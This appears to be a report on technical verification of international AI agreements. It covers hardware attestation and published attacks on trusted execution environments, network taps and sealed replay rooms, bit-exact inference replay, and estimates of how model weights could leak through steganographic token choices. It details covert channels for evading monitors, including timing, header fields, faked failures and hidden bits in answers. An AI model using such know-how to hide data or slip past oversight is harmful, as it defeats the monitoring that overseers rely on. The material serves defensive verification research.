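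KNOX logs every action an agent attempts and whether the rules allowed it, and chains the entries together with hashes. It also records a hash of each model's weights, so a regulator can confirm which model acted. Because signing every entry in hardware would be slow, KNOX creates a signing key inside the protected environment, has the hardware certify that key once, and signs one summary per run. This added less than 1 per cent overhead.

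Duddu and colleagues used open models and simulated tools that returned placeholder answers, so the experiment put no secret at risk. They excluded physical attacks from the study's scope. They acknowledge that the hardware's report covers the software as it was at launch, so the report alone cannot prove that restrictions the program applied later were in force.

The same idea appears in other fields. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) has the hardware sign a safety filter's measurement together with a hash of the input and output, as evidence that the filter ran. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) would let a research applicant's auditor check that a funding agency used its declared model and scoring rules, without revealing either. Bicakci stresses that attestation cannot show that an evaluation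 was fair or scientifically correct. Attestation likewise cannot show that the evaluation behind a safety score was sound.

Running the model on secure hardware takes far less computation than a zero-knowledge proof, and the developer does not have to convert the model to whole numbers. But the hardware's attestation is worthless once someone has extracted the secret inside the chip, whereas a zero-knowledge proof is just as convincing when it comes from a machine the prover has tampered with.

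### Three attacks on protected servers

In autumn 2025 academic teams published three attacks that do this or something close to it. All three require physical access to the server.

| Attack | Systems | Cost of equipment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX, on servers with older DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | Stole an attestation key and forged reports |
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP | Under €50 | Got access to protected memory |
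| TEE.fail | Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, on servers with DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Stole attestation keys and got around Nvidia's protection |

Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. They tried it on four blockchain networks that relied on SGX. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, they joined one network's test version with a forged report, and the network sent them its master secret. A developer that releases weights after checking a report could make the same mistake.

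Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM. The WireTap team then extended its work to newer servers in TEE.fail. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the researchers as saying they took keys from "fully updated machines in trusted status", so installing the latest security updates would not have helped. With those keys, they could also make AI workloads appear to run in Nvidia's confidential mode when they were running outside it. The weak point was the processor next to the AI chip, which a buyer comparing AI chips could easily overlook.

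AMD and Intel did not dispute the results. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no fix because SEV-SNP was never meant to resist physical attacks, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position. In a separate note on the two earlier attacks, Intel says an optional memory-protection mode on its newer processors can help against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel also advises anyone who relies on a protected machine to understand how well its owner physically secures it.

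### Who holds the machine

This answer is reasonable for an ordinary cloud customer, who mostly fears hackers and prying administrators. A large cloud company has guards and cameras, and a theft would damage its reputation. But when a foreign laboratory holds a rival's model, the people with physical access may be the ones trying to steal it. They can take months, practise on identical servers they bought themselves, and spend far more than $1,000.

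Suppose an American developer lends a model to a Chinese laboratory on protected servers. The developer requests an attestation report, finds a genuine signature, a fresh random number and the right measurements, and releases the decryption key for the weights. If the laboratory has already extracted an attestation key from even one chip, the report may have come from an ordinary computer, which would now hold the weights. The developer would get no warning. Intel suggests that owners identify which machines they control, but here that would only confirm that the machine belongs to the laboratory.

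If the model stays in its own country instead, the danger is that the prover deceives the verifier by forging a good score or reading the secret questions. This would be serious, but unlike a theft of weights it can be repaired, because the verifier can write new questions, send inspectors or repeat the test on other equipment.

These laboratory results are stronger evidence that a chip is insecure than that it is secure. If a university team can break a chip with cheap equipment, a state could break it too, probably sooner. A newer chip that no academic has broken has only withstood the published attempts, none of which had an intelligence agency's budget or a manufacturer's secret help. In 2024, RAND's experts gave a top-priority state operation a 40 to 60 per cent chance of success, which now looks too low for the kinds of servers in the table.

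### Can rivals share a chip?

A hardware trojan, a hidden malicious change to a chip's circuits, can be present from the day the chip arrives, so unlike a physical attacker, whoever inserted it doesn't need to reach the machine. Chip companies buy parts of their designs from other firms and send the finished design elsewhere for manufacture and packaging, so many people have a chance to insert a trojan. According to *SALTY* (2025), trojans usually take up very little space and power, and rarely activate during testing. SALTY uses AI to look for them in chip designs, but a clean design does not protect against changes made later in the factory. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026) warns that flaws from before manufacture can go unnoticed until a chip is in use, and that checking for them still takes a lot of human labour.

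*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) concludes that rival states should not rely on any processor that both have to trust. It cites *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers et al., 2026), which surveyed ways to check chips from design to manufacture and found that no single technique gives enough protection. An attacker could hide a flaw in a third-party part of the design, alter the chemical treatment of a few transistors, or swap one piece of silicon for another during packaging, and a software update could not fix any of these.

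Even if a chip has no flaws, a verifier has to trust its manufacturer. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are American companies, so a Chinese verifier who accepts their certificates has to believe that the US government would never make them certify a fake chip. Few governments would believe this after learning that the CIA secretly co-owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold rigged encryption machines to other governments. Baker and colleagues think it may be possible to transfer the power to approve a chip's system software from the manufacturer to a verifier, but the verifier would still have to trust whoever makes the chip.

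Other researchers accept most of this but still want to use secure hardware as one safeguard among several. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that the right standard is tamper-evident hardware, which shows signs of interference, rather than hardware that nobody can break. The IAEA's seals work in much the same way. Aarne (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, proposes combining attestation with tamper-evident cameras and logged access to the building, so that anyone who wanted to open a server would also have to fool the cameras. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, treats hardware as one of four layers, alongside software safeguards, institutions and legal liability, though mainly to prevent misuse of open models.

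Scher and Thiergart are somewhere in between. They consider hidden backdoors a minor concern in most security work but a major one here, because the most capable states are involved. A jointly trusted data centre would need assurance about Nvidia, TSMC, Micron, Intel and many other suppliers, which might take years of collaboration. Open-source processors would be easier to examine, but they are far slower than AI chips. Even so, Scher and Thiergart think several layers of ordinary security might make up for untrustworthy chips.

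The best argument for layered defences is that a backdoor that copies weights is of little use in a sealed room with no network connection, if guards search everyone who leaves. In reply, Cankaya proposes a system in which a bad chip does no harm, because each country uses processors from its own suppliers and watches what the other's equipment sends. Cankaya accepts seals and hardware keys, but never as the only defence. The two camps therefore differ mainly over whether an agreement should ever depend on a shared chip working properly.

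Rivals could also run the same test on an American chip and a Chinese one, and accept the result only if the two agree. Baker and colleagues list Huawei, as well as Nvidia and Google, among the companies that have built or announced confidential computing. Schnabl and colleagues point out that a cheat would have to break both chips to forge the result, but a thief would have to break only one to steal the weights or the questions. If each chip independently has a 10 per cent chance of being broken, the chance of a forged result falls to 1 per cent, while the chance of a leak rises to 19 per cent.

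That trade-off suggests each side of the dispute is right in a different setting. Shared chips can make a test result more believable when the model stays in its home country and inspectors, cameras and repeated tests back them up. When a rival holds the machine, those other safeguards are mostly under its control too, and the chip may be all that protects the weights. Cankaya's scepticism is justified in that case, and today's chips are not good enough to protect the weights on their own.

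Better secure hardware will take time to develop. FlexHEG, a design that Ansari reviews, would seal a small "guarantee processor" into a tamper-proof case with the AI chip to monitor everything going in and out. A small processor with a published design would be much easier for two governments to examine than a whole AI chip, but it would also be a single point of failure. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough data centres to have them. If Anyone Builds It's *Article VII*, part of a draft treaty on AI, would require inspectors to stay on site continuously or the chips to be off until the technology matures, because it expects current chips to have flaws that would let their owners evade remote monitoring.

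## Designs that bring the inspection to the weights

If rival states can each repeat a calculation on their own computers and compare the answers, they do not need a chip that both trust. Cankaya's plan for low-trust verification relies on this idea and assumes the two states are hostile. The weights, training data and customer conversations stay in the prover's data centre. The verifier brings its equipment there, and only hashes and short verdicts leave.

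Cankaya wants equipment that fits existing data centres and takes weeks or months to install. It should cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. Nobody has built the complete system. Cankaya published the plan as a working draft so that specialists could find its mistakes.

### One audit from start to finish

In the prover's data centre, the AI chips that run models for customers work in closed groups of perhaps a few hundred. A network tap sits on every cable that connects a group to the outside.

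1. The question arrives over a cable and the answer goes back the same way. The tap, which the verifier relies on and the prover distrusts, hashes all the traffic in batches, without sorting out which bytes belong to the question.
2. The hashes leave the tap on an optical fibre. A splitter divides the light, so both sides receive the same hashes, and each side records when they arrived.
3. The prover hashes its own copy of the traffic to confirm that the tap is sending correct hashes and nothing else. It stores the traffic and writes a manifest, which states what each group of hashes covers.
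4. Days or months later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and sends its choice over a one-way link to a sealed room in the same data centre.
5. The prover sends the room the original traffic behind those hashes, with the weights and settings needed to repeat the work.
6. In the room, each side's computer hashes the originals to check that they match. It then runs the model on the question again and compares the result with the recorded answer.
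7. Each computer also checks whether the work was allowed, for example whether the model was on an agreed list.
8. If the computers agree, one verdict goes out to both governments. When nothing is wrong, it may contain only the hashes the verifier picked. Otherwise it points to the hashes of the suspicious data.

The verifier's officials never read the conversation. They can also recheck old records with better software, so a cheat has to guess what future software will look for. The reliability of random checks depends on how many are made, so a few thousand are enough even for a very large data centre.

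But maintenance logins, file transfers and other customers' data cross the same cables as answers to customers, and Cankaya does not know how much of the outgoing traffic a verifier could recompute.

Zero-knowledge proofs might one day replace the sealed room. Cankaya estimates that 100 chips running the older zkLLM system could prove about 11,000 requests a day to a model with 13 billion weights. If a day's proofs revealed no forbidden requests, that would limit such requests to about 0.03 per cent of the total for a fleet of 200,000 chips. However, a proof would have to reproduce the chips' rounding to match the recorded traffic exactly, which is still an open problem.

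### Splitters, one-way links and gateways

The two sides have to agree only on the simple optical parts. The simplest kind of splitter is two strands of glass fused so that light from one passes into both. It has no electronics that could hide a program. Either side can examine a splitter under a microscope, or remove one without warning and take it to a laboratory.

The one-way link into the sealed room is a data diode, with only a laser at one end and only a light detector at the other. The prover also puts splitters on the link to detect light travelling the wrong way.

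A rigged tap could send the verifier correct hashes and still hide a message in the light's exact wavelength or timing. The prover therefore passes the signal through its own gateway, which converts the light into an electrical signal and then into new light, and sends it on in batches or at random times. The verifier might suspect the gateway of changing the hashes, so another splitter returns a copy of the gateway's output to the verifier's device for comparison.

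The prover could also hide the results of forbidden work in packets that look like answers to customers. Cankaya and colleagues designed a second gateway to counter this. It sits just inside the point where the data centre decrypts incoming traffic, so it can hash readable text.

The sender of a packet can freely choose parts of its header. For example, a computer opening a connection typically picks one of about 28,000 port numbers, and that choice can hide almost 15 bits. The gateway overwrites such fields with random numbers and keeps a table so that replies still reach the right place. Whoever chose the random numbers could also hide a message in them, so the two sides generate them jointly, using commitments.

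Signals hidden in timing are harder to remove. The gateway can hold packets for 10 milliseconds and release them on a fixed schedule, but the prover could still send signals through the number of packets in each period or the order in which packets from different connections leave. Cankaya and colleagues would close both channels. The prover could still send signals by faking hardware failures and choosing the word at which each one cuts off an answer. From the failure rate that Meta reported while training Llama 3, they estimate that 200,000 chips would have about 96 genuine failures a day, so a prover that stayed within the normal rate could send roughly 1 kilobit a day.

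These measures don't help if data can leave the building another way. Radio signals and power lines are the most serious risks, and Cankaya suggests jammers and power-line filters. The aim is to keep hidden channels below 1 kilobit per second, because reducing them to zero is much harder. At that rate, a secretly trained 2 TB model would take about 500 years to leak, but a short answer to an important question could leak in seconds.

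### What the taps and storage would cost

Cankaya and colleagues estimate the storage needed for a year of outgoing traffic from a data centre with 100,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, each producing 2,000 tokens a second. They assume a wasteful format in which every token travels in its own 200-byte message, so the traffic would fill about 1,260 petabytes. At early-2026 prices, the hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of such a data centre. Sensible packaging and compression could greatly reduce the storage needed.

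The hashing itself is cheap. By their figures, a programmable chip costing about $4,000 could hash 410 gigabits per second using roughly 13 per cent of its circuits, which is more than the 320 or so gigabits per second that the whole data centre would send out.

The size of each hashed batch affects privacy as well as storage. If a predictable message held only one token, the verifier could guess the token from the hash, since there are only about 200,000 possibilities. Cankaya and colleagues recommend putting at least ten tokens in each message, or hashing about 100 packets together.

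### The sealed room

The room would hold at least three computers with different hardware, software and suppliers. The prover trusts one, the verifier another and a third party the last. Splitters give the computers the same inputs, and nothing leaves until their outputs match. A verdict is so short that a rigged computer could hide little information in it. The computer could still leak one bit if it is rigged to give a different output and block the verdict, so Cankaya wants an agreed limit on such failures.

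Repeating the work of a large model takes fast AI chips, which are too complicated for a government to trust even when it buys them itself. Each side therefore pairs its fast chips with a small, simple computer that it does trust. The small computer sends the fast chips only the question and the weights, and withholds the prover's recorded answer. Without that answer, a rigged chip can produce a match only by doing the calculation correctly.

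This arrangement is better for the prover than sending the weights abroad, but it puts machines that the verifier controls next to the weights. Cankaya warns that leaking even a few bits from this room could matter. The room might need only three racks of servers, which would make it much easier to guard than the whole data centre.

Cankaya leaves open where the rest of the verifier's equipment should sit. Somebody has to receive the hashes and choose which ones to check, either in the verifier's country or in an outpost in or near the data centre. If the hashes are sent abroad, the prover could drop some of them on the way. Cankaya suggests that the taps sign a running summary of everything they have sent, so that gaps would show.

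The number of rooms is also undecided. A room in every data centre would keep all the data on site but create more places where data could leak. A single shared room would be easier to defend, but the prover would have to send its secrets there. Cankaya also has not settled on a method for installing the equipment or powering it securely.

### Why the same model can give different answers

All of this depends on getting the same result when a computation is repeated, and AI chips do not always give the same result. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits. It adds 4 to 1,000, gets 1,004 and rounds to 1,000. Adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it instead adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it gets 1,008 and rounds to 1,010.

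An AI chip adds up thousands of numbers at a time by splitting them into groups. The chip's wiring determines the smallest groups, and the software combines them, often differently for different amounts of work. Combining them differently can slightly change the total, which occasionally changes the model's next word. The answers from two runs then diverge from that word on.

| Cause of a difference | Remedy |
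|---|---|
| Chip models group numbers and approximate some functions differently | Record the chip model, then use the same one or imitate it in software |
| New software versions change the order of additions | Record every version |
| A chip serves several customers at once, and their number changes the order | Record the number at each step |
| The developer splits the model across chips in different ways | Record the arrangement |
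| The weights have a different precision | Keep the exact weights in use |
| Parts of a chip add to one total in whatever order they finish | Avoid software that does this |
| The chatbot picks some words at random | Record the starting number of the random generator |

In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) tested how much can be verified from such records. The experiments ran on rented Nvidia chips using vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, two common open-source programs for running models, without special settings for repeatability. The models included versions of Qwen, Mistral, DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi, and the test prompts were typically 10,000 tokens long.

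When the conditions in the table were held constant, repeated runs matched to the last bit, even on different A100 cards at two cloud companies. The number of other requests the chip handled at the same time could change a result, but their content never did. Upgrading Nvidia's CUDA software from version 11.8 to 12.1 changed the model's internal values by 1 to 5 per cent, while upgrading from 12.8 to 12.9 made no difference on the A100.

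The only truly random results came from additions that finish in an unpredictable order. One compressed version of Qwen 3 8B gave varying results with one routine for unpacking its weights but identical results with another. Kimi K2 Thinking varied for a similar reason. A developer can usually avoid such routines, so the randomness is more of an inconvenience than a fundamental obstacle.

### Checking an Nvidia chip without owning one

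Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the rounding of Nvidia chips on ordinary processors. For one type of layer in Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion weights, it reproduced the results of the A100, H100, L40 and L40S without a single wrong bit. For the more complicated attention layers, it matched all 71 million intermediate values for a sequence of 4,000 tokens. It also reproduced a complete pass through the model's 36 layers. A rival country's verifier could therefore check work done on American chips using only processors from its own country.

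Exact matching can reveal unreported work through rounding errors. Suppose the prover reports that a chip was processing 32 requests at once, but it was really processing 40, and the other eight were for forbidden work. The rounding in the 32 reported answers may then differ from what the verifier calculates. This doesn't always work, because some neighbouring numbers of requests give identical results, and in the tests the effect disappeared for prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens.

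Some developers now use software whose results never depend on the number of customers. Cankaya cites DeepSeek-V4, whose makers report minimal loss of speed, while an earlier method slowed models by about 20 per cent. Such software makes checking easier but removes this way of spotting extra requests. An agreement might therefore have to require software whose results change when there are extra requests.

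The computing power needed for checking looks modest. Cankaya considers a model that uses 100 billion weights for each token and a daily sample of 3,200 conversations averaging 6,000 tokens. That sample has about a 96 per cent chance of catching a prover who misreports one record in a thousand. The raw arithmetic would occupy about three high-end server processors, and imitating the rounding would require at least ten times as many.

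The estimate of how many processors the imitation needs is the weak point. An expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed put the overhead of emulating AI chips at about 10,000 times, which would mean some 30,000 processors. This figure and Cankaya's may not be comparable, since Cankaya imitates only the rounding and not the whole chip, but Cankaya's program is an unoptimised prototype. Longer conversations would also need more processors, and ten times as many samples of 100,000 tokens each would take thousands even on Cankaya's assumptions.

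The study covered only Nvidia chips. Most frontier models use a different subset of their weights for each token. Several such models gave repeatable results, but the imitation program does not cover them yet. Cankaya found no new kind of arithmetic in one model of this type and expects that extending the program to them will be straightforward.

### Training is harder to replay

The bit-exact study did not test training, which uses extra calculations to work out how each weight should change. Some common training software adds the results of these calculations in an unpredictable order. Alternatives exist, and Cankaya notes that frontier developers already tend to prefer them because they make training more stable.

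A commenter on Cankaya's draft objected that exact replay requires the entire software stack, including the data pipeline and every custom routine, to behave the same way each time, and that one update could break the replay. The commenter expected this requirement to slow honest work so much that developers would move it to unmonitored machines. Cankaya pointed to the results for running finished models, and the commenter accepted them but maintained that training was "the harder half".

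Cankaya proposes starting with finished models and auditing new ones after training, until better methods exist. That would suit an agreement that pauses all training, because if ordinary use accounts for all of a data centre's chip time, none is left for training. It is much less useful for an agreement that allows some training and limits how developers do it.

Training across several data centres adds a further problem because the links between them carry far more data than the links to customers. Cankaya would treat each site as an island and record a random sample of the traffic between sites, without telling the prover which link the verifier will choose or when. Very large single sites are expected to make the problem rare.

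### A fault or a cheat

Different audit failures call for different responses. If the prover cannot produce the traffic behind a hash, or produces data with a different hash, it fails the audit outright. If repeating the calculation gives a different result, the prover may have lied about the work or the settings, or there may be a technical problem. If the computers in the sealed room produce different results from one another, either side's equipment could be at fault.

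Exact replay helps because the prover can no longer blame a mismatch on rounding. The results are most ambiguous at a later step, when software has to judge the purpose of a conversation. Cankaya suggests using AI "inspector agents" to read the sampled data and flag forbidden uses, such as help with a biological weapon. These agents will sometimes be wrong, and a prover could plant text to mislead them.

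The commenter who raised the problem of training argued that a cheating prover could hide violations among these false alarms as the verifier got used to ignoring warnings. If inspectors checked 3,000 conversations a day and wrongly flagged one in 10,000, they would raise about two false alarms a week. A prover that broke the rules in one conversation in 10,000 would add only about two genuine alarms a week, even if the inspectors caught every violation they sampled. The verifier might need several weeks of data to notice the increase, and would still have to work out which alarms were real.

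Cankaya leaves the investigation itself to politics, but the commenter has a point that the false-alarm rate is a technical property that no procedure can eliminate. Early agreements would do better with rules that a computer can check exactly, such as whether a model is on an approved list, than with rules that take judgment, such as "no covert influence campaigns."

### Six layers instead of one system

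Cankaya tries to make one technical system very hard to defeat, while Baker and colleagues divide verification among the six layers listed at the start of the report. Ideally, those layers would fail for different reasons.

| Layer | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Features inside AI chips | Signed records of the chip's own work | Insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
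| Analogue sensors | Power use, temperature and other physical signals | Wide margins of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | A cheat can choose a few loyal people |
| Interviews | Contradictions between staff accounts | Well-prepared staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Spying and intercepted messages | Other countries cannot easily check it |

Chips offer the most direct view of a calculation, but Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million of them at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Taps and sensors avoid this cost because engineers can add them to existing machines.

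Baker and colleagues would put their main taps between AI chips, where the data shows the calculation more directly. Cankaya would start with the cables leading out, which carry less data, much of it readable text. Taps there can record the results of secret work as they leave, but not the work itself. Taps further inside could help, but Cankaya says in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that their feasibility depends partly on whether the light is still strong enough after a splitter divides it.

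Another possible check is to time a machine's answers to questions about what is in its memory. A machine can read its own memory in about 100 nanoseconds, whereas fetching the same data from another server takes 1,000 to 2,000. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a network probe can distinguish two servers' memories this way.

For analysis, Baker and colleagues propose "trusted clusters", which resemble Cankaya's sealed room. The verifier supplies and runs the computers, while the prover controls the space around them, limits how much information leaves and checks everyone on the way out. A metal enclosure might block radio signals. In Cankaya's version, the prover also has its own computer in the room, which lets the prover confirm each verdict before it is released. A trusted cluster can also be located away from the prover's site, but then the weights would have to be moved there.

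### Evidence from staff

A secret training run would need many people. The paper on OpenAI's GPT-4 names 287 contributors and the one on Google's Gemini names 1,254, and neither list is likely to include everyone who builds and maintains the data centres. Baker and colleagues propose letting employees read some of their employer's declarations in confidence and meet the verifier's staff regularly, so that a government could not quietly cut off contact. The programme could also offer them anonymity and rewards.

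Employees can also expose attacks on the other layers, since somebody has to swap the chip or rewire the tap. This protection may weaken as AI systems take over engineering work and fewer people know what a company is doing. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring these systems to report violations too, though a developer could remove that behaviour.

Ordinary inspections need no new technology, but Ansari notes that they take a lot of labour and don't allow continuous monitoring of a site. The strictest level in one auditing scheme combines short-notice visits, destructive tests of hardware samples and continuous monitoring for deception. The scheme's designers say this level is not yet feasible.

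### Data centres that nobody declared

Even a thorough audit of a known site gives no information about hidden sites. Cankaya agrees that the plan needs a separate system for tracking chips, but treats this as out of scope. Baker and colleagues would follow random samples of chips from factory to destruction, and use satellite images, suppliers' records and intelligence to look for secret sites. Chips sold before the agreement are harder to trace.

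*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) treats a facility with 10,000 H100 chips, or the equivalent, as detectable by outsiders. It acknowledges that this figure comes from a single analysis and that researchers have not studied deliberate concealment enough. Much smaller sites also matter, because a country could run an undeclared 2 TB model on fifteen H200 chips.

Another approach uses tamper-resistant enclosures. In the FlexHEG designs, the sealed guarantee processor beside an AI chip could block forbidden work, and the restriction would apply wherever the chip went. A related idea is a licence that expires, so the chip slows down unless the verifier renews it. A data centre would then be of little use to its owner even if it stayed hidden.

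Whoever controls the licences for such a lock could also use them to switch off another country's AI. Baker and colleagues discuss requiring several parties to approve any enforcement, or giving the verifier the right to see licences but not to refuse them. The lock must also resist tampering for years while held by a state that wants to break it, which remains a major technical challenge. FlexHEG could do more than network taps, but it depends much more heavily on hardware that doesn't exist yet. More recent FlexHEG proposals place more emphasis on monitoring a chip's communications, which makes them more like network taps.

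### What people have built

Many of the parts already have ordinary uses. Cankaya points out that the German stock exchange uses 60 devices to copy and timestamp its network traffic. Researchers at Rice University have reprogrammed a commercial network switch to strip hidden signals from packets at high speed. But a stock exchange trusts its own equipment, and neither system had to withstand two hostile governments at once.

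| Part | State of development |
|---|---|
| Exact replay of finished models | Tested on Nvidia chips, with an exact imitation of a small model |
| Traffic gateway | Software simulation at about 39 megabits per second |
| Taps and replay on one rack | Amodo is building a pilot |
| Monitored racks under attack from a hired team | Lucid Computing is running a project |
| Sealed room with rival computers | Design only |
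| Complete system | Design only |

A single 100-gigabit link carries about 2,500 times as much data as the simulated gateway handled. Cankaya and colleagues expect dedicated hardware to close the gap and think a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months.

In July 2026 leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Amodo's pilot combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200s. It uses DiFR, which accepts small rounding differences, so the pilot alone will not show whether exact replay works in a real data centre.

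Researchers are also working on the sensor layer. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) is about checking a chip's declared work against the electric current it draws. The underlying work includes recordings from H200 chips in which periods of training are hidden among ordinary customer requests, the kind of deception a power meter would have to detect.

A design study can show that its authors have a plausible answer to every attack they thought of, but not what happens when a technician installs a splitter badly or an attacker finds a method they missed. A state could practise in secret on a replica, so a serious test would have to give the attackers the full design and months with working copies. They should try to run hidden training and, separately, to extract the weights through the verifier's equipment. Their failure would be evidence only about attackers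 with similar time, money and skill.

Lucid Computing, a start-up, comes closest to such a test. Its *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project in which a government-funded team of attackers controls the test plan for racks of H100 servers and publishes the results, including failures. The project must detect network traffic above an agreed limit and unauthorised movement of chips, and must estimate computing from power use with an error of no more than 10 per cent. That is a reasonable target for a first test, but a verifier that relied on power readings alone could miss a large amount of computing. In the earlier example of 10,000 chips running for 90 days, a consistent 10 per cent error could hide about 2.2 million chip-hours.

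## Measurements of how much could leak through permitted outputs

Taps can record everything that leaves a data centre, but the model's answers still have to be let out, because customers and inspectors can't use the model without them. A thief who controls the server could therefore try to hide the weights in those answers. The time this would take depends mostly on how many answers are sent out.

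### Hidden data in ordinary answers

Steganography means hiding a message inside an innocent-looking one. A language model writes one token at a time, and at many points several tokens would read equally well. If "large" stands for 0 and "big" for 1, a compromised server could send one bit of a file whenever either word would fit. An accomplice who knew the code could ask ordinary questions, collect the answers and reassemble the file.

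The open model Qwen3 has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, so one token can carry at most log₂ 151,936 ≈ 17 bits. A server that used all of this capacity would produce gibberish. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes that hidden data can make up about a tenth of convincing text.

### How long a leak would take

The basic estimate is

days to leak = model size ÷ (daily traffic × share of traffic that carries hidden data)

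With 1,000 GB of permitted outgoing traffic a day, a 1 TB model would leak in one day if all of that traffic carried its weights, and in 200 days if 0.5 per cent did.

Brown and colleagues refine this in two ways. Only answers sent to the thief's own accounts count as traffic, and the thief can compress the weights first. Their example is a model with 1.8 trillion weights (3.6 TB) and a thief with 200,000 accounts, or 0.2 per cent of the service's daily users. Their assumptions give these times:

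| What each account receives per day | Full model | Compressed 32 times |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| The same, plus one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

A slower theft also gives the defender more time to notice it. If the defender has a 0.1 per cent chance of noticing on any given day, a 6,000-day theft has about a 0.25 per cent chance of finishing unnoticed, while a 188-day theft has about an 83 per cent chance.

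The compression figure is the least certain part. A thief can compress weights more than a developer would, because the thief can repair the damage later with some retraining. Brown and colleagues cut Qwen2-1.5B from 16 bits per weight to 1.15, making it about 14 times smaller, and retrained it. It then scored 54.9 per cent on a test of general knowledge, compared with 56.5 for the original. The larger Qwen2-7B fell from 70.5 to 61.2 per cent when made only seven times smaller, though it got much less retraining. Their claim that compression could reach 100 times is based on how closely the compressed weights of Llama-3-70B matched the originals, and they did not run full tests of that model's abilities.

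### Replaying answers from a known seed

A verifier who has the seed, the starting number for the chatbot's random choices, can also detect hidden data by replaying an answer. If replay is exact, any token that differs is evidence of tampering. If rounding varies, two nearly tied tokens may swap places by accident, and a thief can hide data in swaps that look accidental. Cankaya points out that statistical checks can limit this leakage but can't eliminate it.

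A scheme published in November 2025 measures how much could leak through permitted outputs. It treats the theft as a game between a sender inside the server and a receiver outside. The sender gets a string of random bits, representing part of the weights, and must write an answer from which the receiver can recover the whole string. A "warden" checks the answer against the seed. The defence is secure if the warden rarely flags honest answers and the sender rarely gets the string past the warden.

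In practice, the warden is a trusted server that rechecks a random selection of answers. It can read a finished answer in one pass, which typically uses the hardware three to five times as efficiently as writing the answer token by token. It labels a token safe if rounding could plausibly explain it. Otherwise, it labels the token suspicious if it was among the model's top choices and dangerous if it was not.

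If the warden would accept any of *q* tokens at some point in an answer, the thief can send at most log₂ *q* bits there. The thief can send nothing if only one token is acceptable, one bit if there are two, and three bits if there are eight. Averaging this limit over many answers gives an upper limit on the average leak, whatever code the thief uses.

The scheme was tested on four open models with 3 to 30 billion weights, using 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations. For the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, it cut the possible leak to less than 0.5 per cent of the maximum. This would slow a theft by a factor of more than 200, so one that would otherwise take two days would take over a year.

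That 0.5 per cent is a share of the 17 bits that a token could carry, or about 0.1 bit per token, as Cankaya and colleagues calculate. It doesn't apply to the bytes on the cable, so defenders should count tokens rather than gigabytes. With one token per 200-byte message, 1,000 GB of traffic a day would contain only 5 billion tokens. At 0.1 bit each, a 1 TB model would take about 44 years to leak, compared with 200 days if 0.5 per cent of the bytes carried stolen data.

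The false-alarm rate is less clear. The designers' summary gives a rate below 0.01 per cent, but an appendix gives an example with a rate of 0.1 per cent and a leak of up to 1 bit per token, about ten times the headline figure for the leak. Allowing more false alarms should reduce the leak, so the example's figure is at best a very loose upper limit. The false-alarm rate also applies per token rather than per answer, so at 0.01 per cent, about one in 20 honest 500-token answers would contain a token labelled dangerous.

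Cankaya and colleagues consider a large service with 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second. At only 0.1 bit per token, a hidden channel would carry 40 megabits per second, enough to leak a 1 TB model in under three days. This assumes that every chip is busy and that the thief receives every answer. A thief who received only 0.2 per cent of the answers would need about three years.

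The scheme also assumes that the trusted server runs the right code and leaks nothing itself, that every answer and seed is recorded truthfully, and that no answer leaves without a matching question. The thief must not be able to choose the seeds or predict which answers the warden will check. A company defending its servers against hackers could arrange most of this. It is much harder when the server's owner is the suspect, although taps, commitments and jointly generated random numbers could somewhat reduce the need for trust.

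### An alarm that can run indefinitely

A patient thief might leave too little evidence in any one answer to raise an alarm. The defender can add up weak evidence over many answers, but a test repeated every day will eventually raise a false alarm by chance. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) describes a test that avoids this problem.

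The method works like a series of bets that the server is dishonest. The defender first measures how often honest answers contain a mismatch, meaning a token that differs from the one the replay predicts. Counting mismatches alone is nearly useless, since 41 to 87 per cent of honest answers contained at least one, depending on the model. The test also accounts for how close the two leading tokens were, because rounding can easily reverse a near-tie but rarely reverses a wide gap.

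The defender starts with a score of 1. After answer *j*, the test multiplies the score by

1 + *λ*(*A* − *q*)

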